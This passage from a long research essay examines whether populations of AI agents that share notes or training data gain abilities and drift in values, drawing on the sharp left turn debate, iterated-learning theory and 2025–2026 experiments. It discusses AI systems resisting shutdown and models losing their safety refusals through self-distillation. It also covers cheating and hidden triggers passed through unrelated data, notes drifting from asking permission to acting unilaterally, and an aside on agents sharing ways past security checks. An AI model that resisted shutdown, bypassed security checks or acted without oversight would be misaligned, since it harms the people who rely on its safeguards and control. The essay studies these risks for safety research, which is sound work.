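Nate Soares, also of MIRI, turned the comparison with chimpanzees into a more specific prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022). He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while its alignment does not. He calls this the sharp left turn and models it on human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire served that purpose well enough. When their descendants became able to reason about almost anything, they invented condoms rather than trying to have as many children as possible.

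Soares thinks abilities generalise better than goals because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing similar pushes an AI's goals towards the ones its makers intended. A developer might train a system to accept being shut down in a series of games, and to give good answers to moral questions. Soares expects such habits to fail once the system is capable enough to see that staying on would help it achieve its goals.

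He notes the objection that humans may have pulled ahead through "simply the invention of culture", but he declines to argue the point.

### Pope's argument from culture

A year later Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, built a full argument on that objection. It runs as follows:

1. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost at its death, so a species could improve only through its genes.
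2. Culture let people pass on part of what they learned, and human abilities took off without any sudden improvement in brains.
3. AI development has no comparable bottleneck, because developers already train models on accumulated human knowledge.
4. The human jump is therefore no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

Pope estimates how much learning was lost before humans had culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. If people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, about 120,000 adjustments survive, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows how many adjustments to a brain equal one step of evolution, but it shows why saving even a little of that learning could have had a huge effect. Pope argues that AI developers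 waste far less because they use most of their computing power on one large model, rather than breeding millions of small ones and deleting what each has learned.

In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope says he is arguing only against using human evolution as a guide to AI. Rapid progress could still come from AI systems that speed up AI research or that seek out and improve their own training data. AI research seems to be speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the difference.

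Critics of premise 1 point out that many animals pass on information without genes, for example by teaching their young or leaving them a dam. Pope answers that these channels are saturated, meaning that they give every generation the same head start, while human culture can pass on more each time. The homing pigeons fit this answer, since their routes can only get so short. But the answer changes the premise, because the important step is now a channel that could keep growing. That leaves open why only humans had one, and the explanation may lie in their brains.

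The timing of human progress is a problem for premise 2. On Henrich's account, our ancestors began to accumulate culture millions of years ago, yet the largest gains are recent. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points to the scientific revolution, which came long after culture began and required some people to understand deeply what they were doing. If a species that already has culture can make another large advance, an AI that has inherited human culture might too. The commenter suggests that AI systems could get their own "boost from culture" once they understand enough to make better use of what they have read.

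Premise 3 is convincing about human knowledge. Models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Another commenter calculates that 10 trillion tokens, at one a second, would take about 317,000 years. But people wrote most of that text, and a model stops inheriting from it when training ends. An instance that spends a day finding out which approaches fail loses what it learned when its context is cleared, unless it has written it down somewhere. Shared memory removes this limitation, which Pope ascribes to animals before culture.

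The size of any resulting jump depends on how much the instances had been losing. If 1,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second for a week, they would produce about 30 billion tokens. That is 0.3% of a training set of 10 trillion, and much of it would repeat what the model already knew. By Pope's reasoning, saving this text should therefore produce a far smaller jump than the human one. But volume is a crude measure of value. One note on how to get past a particular company's security check may help the next agent more than a library of general text, because the training data could not have contained that information.

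Pope nearly concedes this point. He thinks it is riskier for AI systems to refine training data than to do AI research, because the feedback could move a model away from human-compatible values, and he accepts that refining data resembles human culture more closely than AI research does. He still thinks the risk is manageable. He also expects AI systems to struggle to become competent in a new field without gathering new data from it. But agents gather new data as they work, since every failed command gives them information about the system they are using.

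### Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) he argues that Pope explains only how ideas arise and pass between people. In his view, progress also requires selection, so that better ideas replace worse ones, and open-ended accumulation, so that people can keep building on the ideas that survive.

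Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense. Their judgement improves with practice. AI systems could already improve on their own at chess, where the rules settle who has won, and in formal mathematics, where the program Lean checks every step. Law, military strategy and philosophy have no such checker. In January 2025 Byrnes thought that public models lacked this full combination of abilities "to any significant degree". A model that noticed an error could not correct its permanent knowledge the way a scientific community corrects its textbooks.

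Part of that assessment, Byrnes's remark that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself, is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Lean version followed a day after the proof, which suggests that the models could judge a long argument before a formal checker confirmed it.

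Populations of models can also select and accumulate knowledge without any change to their weights. DeepMind's mathematics agents, with their library of successful submissions, had all three of Byrnes's ingredients, though they worked in a field where results can be checked very reliably. Advice on how to negotiate or run a laboratory is much harder to filter, so a shared folder may keep bad advice alongside good.

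In the comments on Pope's post, Byrnes raises a further doubt about populations. He argues that a model cannot learn everything from text in its context window that it could learn through changes to its weights. He says that nothing a person could see or hear in ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch, and that having many clones of that person would not help. If he is right, instances with fixed weights can pass on tricks and facts but not deep skills. Another commenter replies that developers can usually train a model on whatever worked in context, which would remove the limit, though more slowly.

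To explain why alignment might fail, Byrnes tells a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them drives such as a taste for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, sees that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. She returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People have changed their surroundings without anyone redesigning the human brain, and the old drives now produce behaviour she never planned. In the discussion under *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes distinguishes this kind of change both from making models larger and from having AI systems redesign AI.

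The story fits a population of instances well, since their weights stay fixed while the stock of methods available to them grows. It is weaker as a prediction of disaster, because Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can read a shared folder every day and delete what they dislike. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a big difference, but doubts that people will keep up with what AI systems work out. He also expects the sharp left turn to be gradual despite its name, perhaps taking a couple of years.

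### Which human limits bind AI instances

Culture is so valuable to people partly because it helps them overcome the limits of a single brain. AI instances have some of these limits but not others.

| Human limit | How culture gets round it | Does it bind AI instances? |
|---|---|---|
| Short lives | Knowledge outlives its discoverer | Yes, for whatever an instance learns after training |
| Slow speech | Writing reaches many people at once | Much less, though instances still mostly exchange text |
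| No merging of memories | People teach, compare notes and specialise | Partly: developers can copy a context, but combining two is harder |

People spend much of their short lives learning. Henrich says that male hunters are fastest and see best in their early 20s, but that the best hunters are between 36 and 40, because they need years to learn about animals and tracks. A new instance of an AI model skips those years of learning for anything in its training data. But it starts with none of what other instances have discovered since, and it may have only hours to learn it.

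Communication is a smaller obstacle for AI agents than for people because they read and write far faster, though a crowded message board can still overwhelm them. The agents described so far mostly write messages and files, but Patel imagines future AI systems that send one another their entire state of mind.

AI instances differ most from people in how their memories can be merged. A developer can copy an instance with everything in its context, so that a hundred successors begin with the same experience, which no human teacher can do for students. The successors would also share every mistake in the original. Combining the experience of two instances is harder, because both histories have to fit into one context window, or someone has to summarise them or train on them.

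Removing human limits may also remove some sources of innovation. Henrich attributes many innovations to chance meetings, as well as to lucky copying errors. He cites a study that found Silicon Valley companies drew on each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. He worries that a very uniform AI population would lack such accidents, as well as the shocks that force people to try something new.

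### Why the answer could favour either side

Even if culture made humans powerful, it doesn't follow that safety researchers should study populations of models. A model trained on most of what people have written may already have most of the benefit of human culture, and tests of a single instance would then reveal it. Supporters of single-model research can cite Pope for this point. The culture-first view favours studying populations only if instances add a good deal that was not in their training.

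Even if individual intelligence turns out to matter more than culture, it could still give researchers a reason to study populations. Chimpanzees in human homes were surrounded by culture but could use little of it. A more capable model can write more accurate notes and better judge which notes to trust, so improving individual models may also make sharing more productive. Similarly, *GlossoGen* found that only fairly strong models could develop a language. A shared folder that didn't help one model might make its successor much more capable.

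An agent that keeps notes for months is also hard to classify as an individual or a population. Each time its context is cleared, a new instance starts and learns from what an earlier one wrote. A developer could call this one agent with a long memory, while an anthropologist could call it a chain of teachers and pupils. Human history cannot settle whether several such chains that read one another's notes would get further than a single chain with the same computing power, because no human society has consisted of copies of one person.

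## How repeated copying changes what is copied

The second premise of the argument for studying populations is that what members pass on changes as it is copied. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this with stories in 1932. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. His best-known story, a Native American tale called "The War of the Ghosts", became shorter, lost details that puzzled his English readers, and came to resemble stories they already knew.

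In a transmission chain, each participant learns from the previous one's output and produces the next one's input. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) used this design to study an invented language. They made up 27 random words for 27 pictures of moving coloured shapes. The first participant studied about half of the pairs and then had to name all 27 pictures. Those answers became the language the next participant learned. There were four chains of ten people each. Nobody guessed that they were learning from another participant, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had not studied.

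The languages became much easier to learn. Near the end of some chains, people reproduced all 27 labels perfectly after seeing only half of them, because the languages had shrunk to between two and five words. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that spiralled. The participants were only trying to copy, but each remembered simple patterns better than exceptions, so the exceptions disappeared.

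In a second experiment, the only change was that when a word stood for several pictures, Kirby and colleagues showed the next participant only one of them. The languages now kept between 12 and 23 words, and in one chain the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement. So the outcome depended on which examples reached the next learner as well as on the learners' habits.

If AI instances copy notes in a similar way, they may distort rules that have exceptions. "Ask before deleting files, unless you created them yourself" could become "ask before deleting files" or, worse, "you can delete files".

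### Where a chain ends up

Iterated learning is the general name for learning from someone who learned in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where it leads. Their learners have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some conclusions over others before seeing any data. The model expresses this as a prior, which gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h). After seeing data d, a learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the evidence:

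P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

The result is called the posterior. The learner then samples from it, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 70% has a 70% chance of being adopted. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a long chain of such learners, all with the same prior, the probability that a learner holds h approaches its prior probability, P(h), whatever the first learner believed.

The proof is short. Suppose the chain has reached the point where a learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data that this learner produces then appear with exactly the frequencies, P(d), that the next learner expects. Adding up over all possible data, the next learner adopts h with probability

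Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

so the chain stays where it is. It also reaches this point from anywhere else, provided that learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other. The first learner's belief enters the chain only once, but the prior affects every step.

Take two hypotheses about how to work: A, "check with a person first", and B, "just go ahead". Every learner gives A a prior of 0.6 and B a prior of 0.4. Each learner writes one note, which matches what the writer believes 90% of the time. A reader who sees an A-note holds A with probability

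0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93

and the same calculation for a B-note gives 0.14. If the first learner holds B, the second sees an A-note 10% of the time and a B-note 90% of the time, so the second holds A with probability 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.22. The probability is 0.36 after two steps, 0.54 after five and 0.59 after ten, and it tends to 0.6. A chain that starts at A falls towards 0.6 from the other side, reaching 0.64 after five steps.

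Clearer notes slow this down but don't change where it ends. If notes match their writers' beliefs 99% of the time, a chain that starts at B has only a 0.11 probability of holding A after five steps and takes 17 steps to get halfway to 0.6. If notes always match, as when instances copy a script exactly, the belief never changes and the theorem does not apply.

People have behaved roughly as the theorem predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes chains of people who learned how one quantity depends on another. The chains converged within four generations on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

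### How a weak bias becomes a strong one

Many learners, instead of sampling, adopt the hypothesis that looks most likely, which gives them the best chance of matching their teacher. In the example above, this removes the bias. A reader of an A-note picks A and a reader of a B-note picks B, so the prior never changes the decision and the chain ends at 0.5.

The result changes if some notes are ambiguous. Suppose half of them describe situations in which A and B recommend the same thing. A reader of such a note can rely only on the prior, so they pick A every time, even if the prior favors A only slightly. A chain at B now moves to A in 55% of steps, and a chain at A moves to B in 5%. In the long run, a chain spends 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.05), or about 92%, of its time at A.

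| How learners choose | Prior for A | Long-run share holding A, no ambiguous notes | Long-run share holding A, half the notes ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the posterior | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sample from the posterior | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pick the likeliest | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Pick the likeliest | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

For learners who pick the most likely hypothesis, a bias of 51 to 49 has the same effect as one of 60 to 40. The effect depends on which hypothesis they favour and how often the evidence leaves the choice open.

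*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths) reports a larger effect in a model with 256 possible languages. Learners considered any one fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language, and fully regular languages made up about 2% of the prior. Yet when each learner saw just three examples and picked the likeliest language, the chain ended up at a fully regular language about 84% of the time, compared with 58% when each learner saw ten. This suggests that short handoff notes between AI instances will amplify a model's habits more than long notes will, because short notes leave more for the reader to fill in.

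Sampling does not always protect a chain from amplification either. In *When extremists win* (2017), Navarro, Perfors and colleagues imagined jurors who vote one after another, each seeing the previous juror's vote. They have all heard the same trial, so the earlier vote contains no new evidence, but they treat it as if it did. Each juror starts with a 60% leaning towards the plaintiff, and the chain drifts to 67%. Copies of one model may make the same mistake. When one copy reads a note giving another's opinion, it learns little beyond what its own training already supplied, but it may treat the opinion as independent support.

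Language models can behave like either kind of learner, depending on their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. At a temperature of one, they sample from their own probabilities, and near zero they nearly always take the likeliest word. The parallel is loose because temperature affects the choice of each word rather than each belief, but it is a reason for developers who run agents at low temperature to check for amplified habits.

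### Chains of language models

In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran an early test of this kind, using stories from experiments with people. When ChatGPT repeatedly summarised its own summaries, it tended to keep the same sorts of content that people keep, including threats, bad news and gender stereotypes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes the subject of a 2024 study by Perez and colleagues as the drift of text toward attractors, the states that chains approach from many different starting points. Perez and colleagues found that the pull was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom.

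*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models repeatedly rephrased a sentence or translated it into another language and back. Some chains ended in a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. The outcome depended partly on the temperature and partly on the first sentence. By the theorem, the starting point eventually stops mattering, but a real population may finish its work long before then.

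Few chain studies have measured values, and those that have found little drift along the chain. *ValueFlow* (2026) used three instances of the model Qwen3-8B, one to plan a text, one to draft it and one to revise it. A separate model rated how strongly each version expressed a given value, and the ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. Iterated learning predicts this, because the first text came from the same model and the chain probably began close to that model's bias. A better test of drift would start the chain away from that bias.

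*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international opinion study, and had them hold repeated conversations. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of them drifted by the stricter of two measures. But both measures used the first two conversations as their baseline, so errors already present in those conversations would not count as drift. The values of the simulated society as a whole still ended up distorted, with many people who should have been balanced between survival and self-expression leaning towards survival. The model had often misrepresented its characters from the start. Repeated copying was not needed to produce that error, so a test of one instance in its first conversation could have found it.

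### Copying through training

When a new model trains on an older model's text, what it copies is stored in its weights. Repeating this can cause model collapse, the narrowing of outputs mentioned earlier. Guo and colleagues tested whether iterated learning explains the order in which things disappear from the outputs. They trained a model on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 more, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and continued for ten generations. Starting from a fresh copy gave each generation the same initial bias, as the theorem requires. The models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, are fairly old and small.

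Many of the changes resembled those in the experiments with people. Irregular verb forms declined by 43% in English. Rare forms disappeared early: "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while common forms such as "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared sooner than plain sentence patterns.

Guo and colleagues also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they began instead with artificial text that was already highly regular, the score started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. Different starting points led to nearly the same score, which fits the theorem. Guo and colleagues describe the match between training and Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical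 equivalence.

A different training loop produced far more worrying drift. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes a model trained as its own teacher. In each round, the teacher was the current model with a remark such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls" added to its prompt, and the student was the same model without the remark. Training pushed the student to choose words as the teacher would, and the student then became the next teacher. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original model had refused or answered safely.

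After repeated rounds with "Excellent", Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a separate safety benchmark, up from 31%. Phi-4 14B's compliance rose from 26% to 94%. Adding the remarks to either original model's prompt had not made it more compliant, so an evaluator who tried them once would have seen no warning. Performance on mathematics and on following instructions also held up. Compliance also rose, to as much as 64%, when simulated users praised the model's refusals.

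Abdel Sadek and colleagues took these figures from the training stage with the highest harmfulness scores, so they show the models at their worst, not where they settled. With the same remark, a variant that trained on the student's own answers had a smaller effect, bringing compliance to between 47% and 57%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem, but harmless prompts that the researchers had selected for the purpose did.

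In the theorem, all learners start with the same bias, but in this loop each student inherits weights that previous rounds have altered, so the bias changes as well. Measuring the first model's bias is therefore not enough to predict the last model's bias.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a form of transmission that, unlike those in the earlier examples, can't be seen by reading the text. They called it subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trains on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

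Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student came from the same original model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate any output of the other tends to move its weights toward the other's, which can bring along traits unrelated to the output.

Later work has weakened the requirement for a shared origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was much weaker. A student passed the paper's test if its preference for the teacher's animal ended up stronger than that of every student in a comparison group. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in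 the probability of naming the animal. Between Pythia and OLMo, a model family with a different design, 14% passed, with a median rise of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it does, but Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model.

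Hidden transmission can pass on behaviours such as cheating, as well as preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on number lists from this teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another experiment, a student learned to answer some prompts in French if they contained a woman's name, although its training data contained neither names nor French. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through scores, when the student trains only on its own answers and the teacher only grades them.

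The training changed all these students' weights, so the results apply only to the slowest of the three channels by which instances pass things on. An agent's weights don't change when it reads another agent's file. But a developer who trains the next model on a population's logs might pass on a bad habit even after deleting every message that shows it, especially if the old and new models share an origin.

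*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) noted in August that subliminal learning experiments had covered only a single round of training, and asked whether traits would last for several. The next month Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, reported that traits can. They trained a model to love owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists written by the owl-loving one, and repeated this for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate was 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

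The trait was therefore fading towards the original model's preferences, as the theorem would suggest, but after the first step it lost only about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation. It probably persisted more in these chains than it would in most, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for producing a lot of usable data.

They also found that a trait can be present without appearing in what the model says. When they removed the model's usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the shift towards owls on every question. A behavioural test under one set of instructions can therefore miss a trait that would appear under another.

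### Could a test of one model predict the drift?

If a population's notes drift towards the model's own bias, or prior, evaluators may not need to run the population. They could ask many separate instances what they would do with no notes to read, and treat the answers as a forecast. This is a serious point in favour of single-model testing. However, the forecast assumes that learners sample from the possible answers, and learners that always pick the most likely answer can end up far from their prior.

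A somewhat different test avoids that problem. An evaluator gives an instance a B-note and records how often it writes an A-note in response, then does the reverse. For a chain with two possible kinds of note, the formula that Griffiths and Kalish use gives

long-run share of A-notes = (rate of B to A) / (rate of B to A + rate of A to B)

In the first worked example, 21.4% of B-notes lead to A-notes and 15.5% of A-notes lead to B-notes. From these rates, the formula gives 58% A-notes, the same share that a population writes when 60% of its members hold A and notes are right 90% of the time. The method works for both kinds of learner and needs only one instance at a time. But it tests how a model changes what it reads, while the usual safety test starts with a blank context. Real notes also vary in far more than two ways, so evaluators would have to decide which differences to count.

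Mixing models makes the forecast harder. Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which half the learners strongly expected a grammatical rule to apply in about 9% of sentences, and half weakly expected it to apply in 67%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains settled at 27% because the learners with weak expectations followed whatever they read, while the others hardly changed. Similarly, a few instances of a model with strong expectations might set the norms for a larger number of instances of models with weak ones. Averaging how the models behave alone would give the wrong answer, but if the models take turns at random, evaluators could still predict the result by averaging the rates at which each one changes notes.

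Selection by success can push a population away from its initial bias. Suppose B-holders in the first worked example finish their jobs sooner, so the shared folder keeps their notes twice as often as those of A-holders. In a large population, the share holding A settles at 0.36 instead of 0.6. Most members now "just go ahead", even though they all started out preferring to check first. Testing the model alone would not reveal this shift, because the rule for keeping notes causes it.

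Selection can also preserve features that copying would otherwise destroy. When Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and consistency, sentence structure stayed systematic, scoring 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping a random 70% gave 0.33, about the same as keeping everything. The quality filter did not stop the loss of irregular verbs, but slowed it to 15%. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied the case in which a model's owner and its users both choose which outputs it will learn from. They proved that no selection rule of the kind they modelled can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the starting point irrelevant.

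Finally, the theorem assumes that learners receive only what their predecessor produced, whereas working agents also get new information from the world, which can correct errors that build up along a chain. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* cites a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had only two lives, then wrote advice for the next player. Performance rose along the chains almost as fast as it did for single players with unlimited lives. In one of the models in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), chains did better than individuals even when learners could pass on very little, but communication errors in that model happened to push beliefs towards the truth.

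Outside input can introduce bad values as easily as good information. *ValueFlow* planted a value in the planner, and the drafter and reviser passed it on almost undiminished, though neither was told to promote it. Three steps are too few to show whether the value would have faded in a longer chain. If the notes were as clear as those in the 99% example, most of it would remain after ten steps.

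## Whether AI agents that share methods become more capable

The claim that groups gain abilities no member could develop alone comes from research on people, but researchers can test it on AI agents more directly. They would give the same task to:

1. agents that share what they find
2. the same number of agents working apart, with the same total computing power
3. one stronger model working alone

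The fair comparison for agents that share methods is a group of agents working apart, because extra attempts alone tend to improve a group's best result. Comparing the sharing group with a stronger single model also matters, because developers keep replacing their models and testing the new ones. If a group of today's agents can do only what next year's model will do alone, developers will find the ability when they test that model, though later than the group had it. If sharing takes a group beyond any single model, developers may never find the ability by testing models alone. The message boards that OpenAI's agents built in 2026 cannot settle this question, because nobody planned them as an experiment.

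### Sharing against working apart

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) comes closest to making all three comparisons. Most of its tests used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents worked in teams. Each agent had its own context, but teammates shared a directory for discoveries, failures and scores. The agents had no assigned roles, but the prompt told each one to start with a different approach and to adopt another agent's only after seeing a clearly better result.

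Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working separately. It took 33 separate agents to match the teams. On one game, none of 64 lone agents succeeded, while teams of five won 65% of the time. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but separate agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to reach the same success rate. Giving one agent five times as many moves did not let it match the teams on either of the two games where Park and colleagues tried this. However, all of the teams' wins came from four of the 25 games.

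A longer task shows how such gains arise. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. One built a 5,329-byte program that reused a single component nine times, and the other three adopted the design within ten minutes. Another agent found a more compact way to do the final scoring, which reduced the size to 3,120 bytes. Further changes by two others reduced it to 1,983. The first agent's version was larger by then, but the agent combined it with another agent's scoring method and reached 1,959. That other agent then made a last adjustment that saved two more bytes.

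The best agent working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human program Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461. The team kept its lead when Park and colleagues counted total tokens instead of hours. The team's work meets the four core criteria for cumulative culture, since agents changed a design, copied one another's changes, improved the result and repeated the process. It also includes recombination, one of the extended criteria. There were few runs of this length, so luck may explain part of the team's lead.

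Anthropic's trial of 45 agents was larger but is harder to interpret. The agents shared a forum and had identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, while agents working apart used 6.5 million to find 21. The group therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the agents working apart.

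Most of this apparent threefold advantage comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic told the separate agents to focus on each project's core code but let the group search anywhere, and about half of the group's findings were outside the core. Within the core, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in cost. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods found more than either alone. Members of the group built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform separate agents in future. To show that the forum helped, Anthropic would need to compare the group with 45 separate agents that were also free to search anywhere.

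### Training on shared solutions

The agents in those experiments passed on methods as text, but in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), a population of models put what it learned into its weights. The system, POLIS, combined four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. In each round, the models separately tried to solve new problems. The other models then checked each solution and discarded it if any of them objected. The models ranked the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, stored the best in a shared memory, and trained on them once enough had accumulated.

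Zhuang tested the models on four sets of mathematics and science questions:

| Model | Average score before training | Best method without a group | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

POLIS raised the models' scores by 8.8 to 18.9 points, but its advantage over the best method that trained each model in isolation was only 2.9 to 6.5 points. That advantage may still overstate the value of sharing, because POLIS uses extra computing power to have three models check every solution, and the table compares only accuracy, not the computing power used.

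Peer checking mattered most. With every part in place, the four models averaged 54.8. Without checking, they trained on one another's unchecked answers and averaged 37.8, below their average of 41.5 before training. Removing the shared memory lowered the average to 49.6, close to the 50.4 of the best isolated method.

In the terms of Henrich's model, discarding bad solutions before anyone learns from them reduces the typical loss in copying, which may be why four models were enough. Zhuang also found that a mixed population improved faster and further than populations of similarly sized models, probably because different models make different mistakes and so catch one another's errors better. A developer who ran POLIS with four copies of one model might therefore see a smaller gain.

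### When sharing does not help

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) makes the strictest comparison of token use, counting every token a population used for learning, including those used to discover a method that others later copied. Its agents wrote skill files, which are instructions that an agent reads before attempting a task. In each of 49 rounds, each of the five agents in a population could revise a file, test one, copy a peer's or leave its collection unchanged. Each agent was rewarded only for its own performance at following detailed instructions.

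At equal cost, populations whose agents could copy each other's files scored 0.1 percentage points higher than separate learners with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 point higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference was statistically significant. Copying helped GLM find good files sooner, and it reduced GPT-OSS's use of learning tokens by a third, partly because an agent that copied a file didn't have to test a new one.

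These populations still met the core criteria for cumulative culture. Agents revised files, others copied and revised them again, and performance improved. By the last round, 83% of the files in use in the GPT-OSS populations and 57% in the GLM populations had gone through this cycle. A population can therefore accumulate culture without being more capable than the same agents working apart.

Copying also reduced the variety that later improvements depend on. By the end, the five files in use in a GPT-OSS population usually all descended from one early revision, whereas separate learners had nearly five independent lines of descent. GLM populations kept 2.3 lines on average, compared with five for separate learners. Agents that all copy an early success may never find a better approach that looks worse at first.

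Jha and colleagues saw the same problem in a simpler experiment, in which ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs. When agents running GPT-OSS-20B copied an option, it was better than the best they had found alone 93% of the time. But once agents had seen a good option, they explored fewer others. Agents running another model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes used up all their tokens deciding whether and whom to copy, and completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they worked apart. A simple algorithm that used no language model did benefit from watching its peers, so useful information was available but the language models used it badly.

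The timing of copying also mattered. When Jha and colleagues required GLM agents to spread four observations of their peers across the run, the populations finished 3.0 points above separate learners and 2.4 points above populations that made all four observations early. Waiting gives agents time to discover something worth copying. The result resembles Derex and Boyd's finding that partly connected groups of people accumulated more than fully connected ones.

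Park and colleagues identified two further conditions for sharing to help. When they divided one agent's usual number of moves among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent, because none of its members could explore enough to have much to share. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks in which agents often cannot tell which of two partial solutions is better, two agents working together did no better than two working apart.

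Agents can also fail to share important information, or dismiss it when others share it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that favoured the right one. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. With most models, a majority of the group chose the right option in only 17% to 36% of cases, although groups of the strongest model tested, Mythos 5, did so in about 85%.

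### Who shares, and what they gain

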